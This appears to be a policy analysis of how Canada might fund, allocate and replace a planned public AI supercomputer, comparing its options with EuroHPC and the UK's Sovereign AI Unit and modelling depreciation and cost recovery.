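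Leaving the machine idle for long would be expensive. The middle estimate is 6,230 GPUs for $623 million, which is about $11.5 million a month when spread over the 54 months from October 2028 to March 2033. For a first phase a quarter of the size, each idle month would cost about $2.9 million.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada is using near-term AI systems as a "bridge toward long-term solutions", according to its *Accelerated AI Investments*. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada has an $83.6 million agreement with the Alliance to expand AI computing. The federal register of grants lists the agreement as running from April 2025 to March 2028, so it would end six months before the new machine's target date. The near-term systems would remain, but the Alliance might need other money to keep supporting them.

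### Competing claims on computing time

A single project could use much of the machine. Repeating Meta's largest Llama 3.1 training run would take the whole middle-case machine about twelve weeks. In that time, about 250 projects could instead use 50,000 GPU-hours each.

The case for a few large projects is that smaller ones can run elsewhere. Canada would be paying for a fast network that links thousands of GPUs, and a job that needs only eight gains little from it. But training a general-purpose language model would be a poor use of twelve weeks, since anyone can already download stronger models than Llama 3.1. A large model of the climate or of proteins, trained on data that companies have little reason to collect, would be easier to justify.

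The EU has separate tracks for different kinds of work. Review takes six months for extremely large projects and one month for scientific projects that use AI, according to slides from EUSPA (2026), the EU's space agency. A similar split in Canada would let a small team start quickly while experts spent longer reviewing a request for a quarter of the machine.

The EU has also published a limit for industry, which may use up to 30 per cent of the time that EuroHPC JU controls, according to Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts its share at 35 to 50 per cent of each machine, depending on the type, and the host countries control the rest. The industry limit is therefore 10.5 to 15 per cent of a whole machine, which would be about 650 to 930 GPUs on the middle-case Canadian machine.

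The operator has to keep sensitive data apart from other work, which can leave GPUs idle. If it set aside 10 per cent of the GPUs for health records and similar data, and researchers used only half of those, about 310 GPUs would sit idle, almost half as many as Fir has. The operator could reduce the waste by moving servers between the secure and open sections as demand changed, but it would have to erase and check them each time.

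### The British model for start-ups

Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit invests in AI start-ups and can award each one up to one million free GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

A year has 8,760 hours, so one million GPU-hours equals about 114 GPUs running continuously for a year. That is 2.1 per cent of Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs. A company that wanted to finish sooner could use 457 GPUs for three months.

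The unit's first equity investment was in Callosum, which makes AI infrastructure software. Six other start-ups received computing time, including Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology, and Twig, which designs microbes in automated laboratories. If all six received the maximum, they would use about 12.6 per cent of the machine for a year.

Granting start-ups time on the public machine would fill a gap in Canada's plans, because the access fund excludes the youngest ones. They would not need to find any cash, and the money would stay with a Canadian operator. But officials would have to pick a few companies, and each award would leave researchers less time on the machine. Britain's unit works like a venture capital fund and can share in a company's success by taking equity. ISED has not given either layer of SCIP that role.

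### Access to European machines

Canada became the 39th participating state of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) promised that Canadian researchers and businesses would now be able to apply for time on JUPITER in Germany. JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful systems in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It has about 24,000 GPUs, nearly four times the middle estimate for Canada's machine.

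Canadians will have to compete for this time with applicants from 38 other countries. Access is free under EuroHPC JU's general terms. Users must acknowledge the machine in their publications, take part in events about their results and submit a report at the end.

Companies may benefit sooner than academics, who already have a public system in Canada. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes a "Playground" track that gives small companies and new users access within two working days, and a "Large Scale" track that gives projects needing more than 50,000 GPU-hours access for up to a year. A Canadian start-up might therefore get time on a public supercomputer in Europe two years before it can apply for time on one in Canada.

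How long the access will last is less certain. EuroHPC JU reserves the EU's share of time on its newer machines for users in the EU and in countries associated with certain EU programs. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EU and Canada discuss recent R&I policy developments* (2026), Canada qualifies through Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, but only as a member of its second pillar. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and Canada has not yet negotiated its place in the next program. Canada's new status as a participating state may be enough to keep the access, but the government should get written confirmation.

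Solomon told McLauchlan that Canada would be open to adding its machine to the European network. That could help Canadians work with European teams, but Europeans would presumably expect time on the machine in return. Lending them 10 per cent of the machine in the middle case would take 623 GPUs away from Canadian users. The government could ask for equal time on JUPITER, so that Canadians could run jobs too large for their own machine.

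### What the machine would be worth in 2033

ISED required bidders to explain how they would keep the machine running after the federal money ends, including their plans for long-term funding, cost recovery and expansion. Bidders also had to estimate the equipment's value on 31 March 2033 using a recognised accounting standard, and state how long each type of equipment would last.

Straight-line depreciation, the simplest method, takes the same amount off the value each year. If equipment costs *C*, lasts *L* years and is *t* years old, its remaining value is *C*(1 − *t*/*L*), or zero once *t* reaches *L*. The table applies this to $623 million of hardware, assuming the machine opens in October 2028.

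| Expected life of the hardware | Bought all at once in 2028 | Half bought in 2028, half in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | $0 | $117 million |
| Five years | $62 million | $187 million |
| Six years | $156 million | $260 million |

These are accounting values, and the operator might get much less if it sold the chips. But hardware with no book value can still do useful research. Canada's Narval cluster opened in 2021, and the Alliance was still allocating time on it in 2025. The building, power equipment and cooling should last much longer than the GPUs, so a replacement machine could reuse at least some of them.

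The operator would need money even to keep the old machine running. If running costs took the same share of the budget as at Isambard-AI, they would be about $45 million a year. Replacing $623 million of hardware every five years would add $125 million a year, for a total of $170 million.

The federal government is the most likely source of funding. The Canada Foundation for Innovation normally pays up to 40 per cent of a project's cost, so it could contribute $249 million to a replacement of the same size. Provinces, universities and companies would have to find the other $374 million. A province might help if the machine were located there, but it would have less reason to pay for users elsewhere.

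### Permanent funding or cost recovery

Supporters of cost recovery can argue that companies should pay for computing time that helps them make money. Charges also discourage users from requesting more than they need, a known problem with free allocations. An operator with its own income would depend less on each federal budget.

But companies would have to use most of the machine to pay for its replacement. Suppose users keep the 6,230 GPUs busy 85 per cent of the time, which gives about 46.4 million GPU-hours a year. Dividing the $890 million by the hours available from October 2028 to March 2033 gives a cost of about $4.25 per GPU-hour. If companies paid that price and researchers paid nothing, the revenue would be:

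| Industry's share of the time | Revenue a year | Share of running costs covered | Share of running and replacement costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | 44% | 12% |
| 25% | $49 million | All | 29% |
| 50% | $99 million | All | 58% |
| 86% | $170 million | All | All |

Doubling the price would halve the share of machine time that companies would need to buy, but many of them would then go to a commercial cloud. Revenue would also fall as the hardware aged, because few companies would pay $4.25 for an hour on a five-year-old chip, so the operator would earn least just before it needed to buy a new machine. If companies could use the access fund to pay the charges, much of the revenue would be federal money.

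The case for permanent federal funding, like the case for building a public machine, is that most academic research earns no income. A commitment beyond 2033 would also help the operator keep specialist staff, who may otherwise start to leave a year or two before the money runs out. The main disadvantage is that future governments would be committed to spending about $170 million a year, even if renting GPUs became much cheaper than owning them. An independent review before each replacement of the machine would limit that risk.

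The federal government should pay for replacements, and companies should cover part of the running costs. At the price above, selling companies 10 per cent of the machine's time would cover nearly half of the running costs and leave 90 per cent of the time for research.

The government would have to decide on a replacement well before 2033. If the tender took as long as Mimer's and the installation as long as Arrhenius's, a replacement that opened in April 2033 would need a tender by March 2031. If federal budgets stay in the autumn, the 2030 budget would have to include the money, only about two years after the first machine opened.
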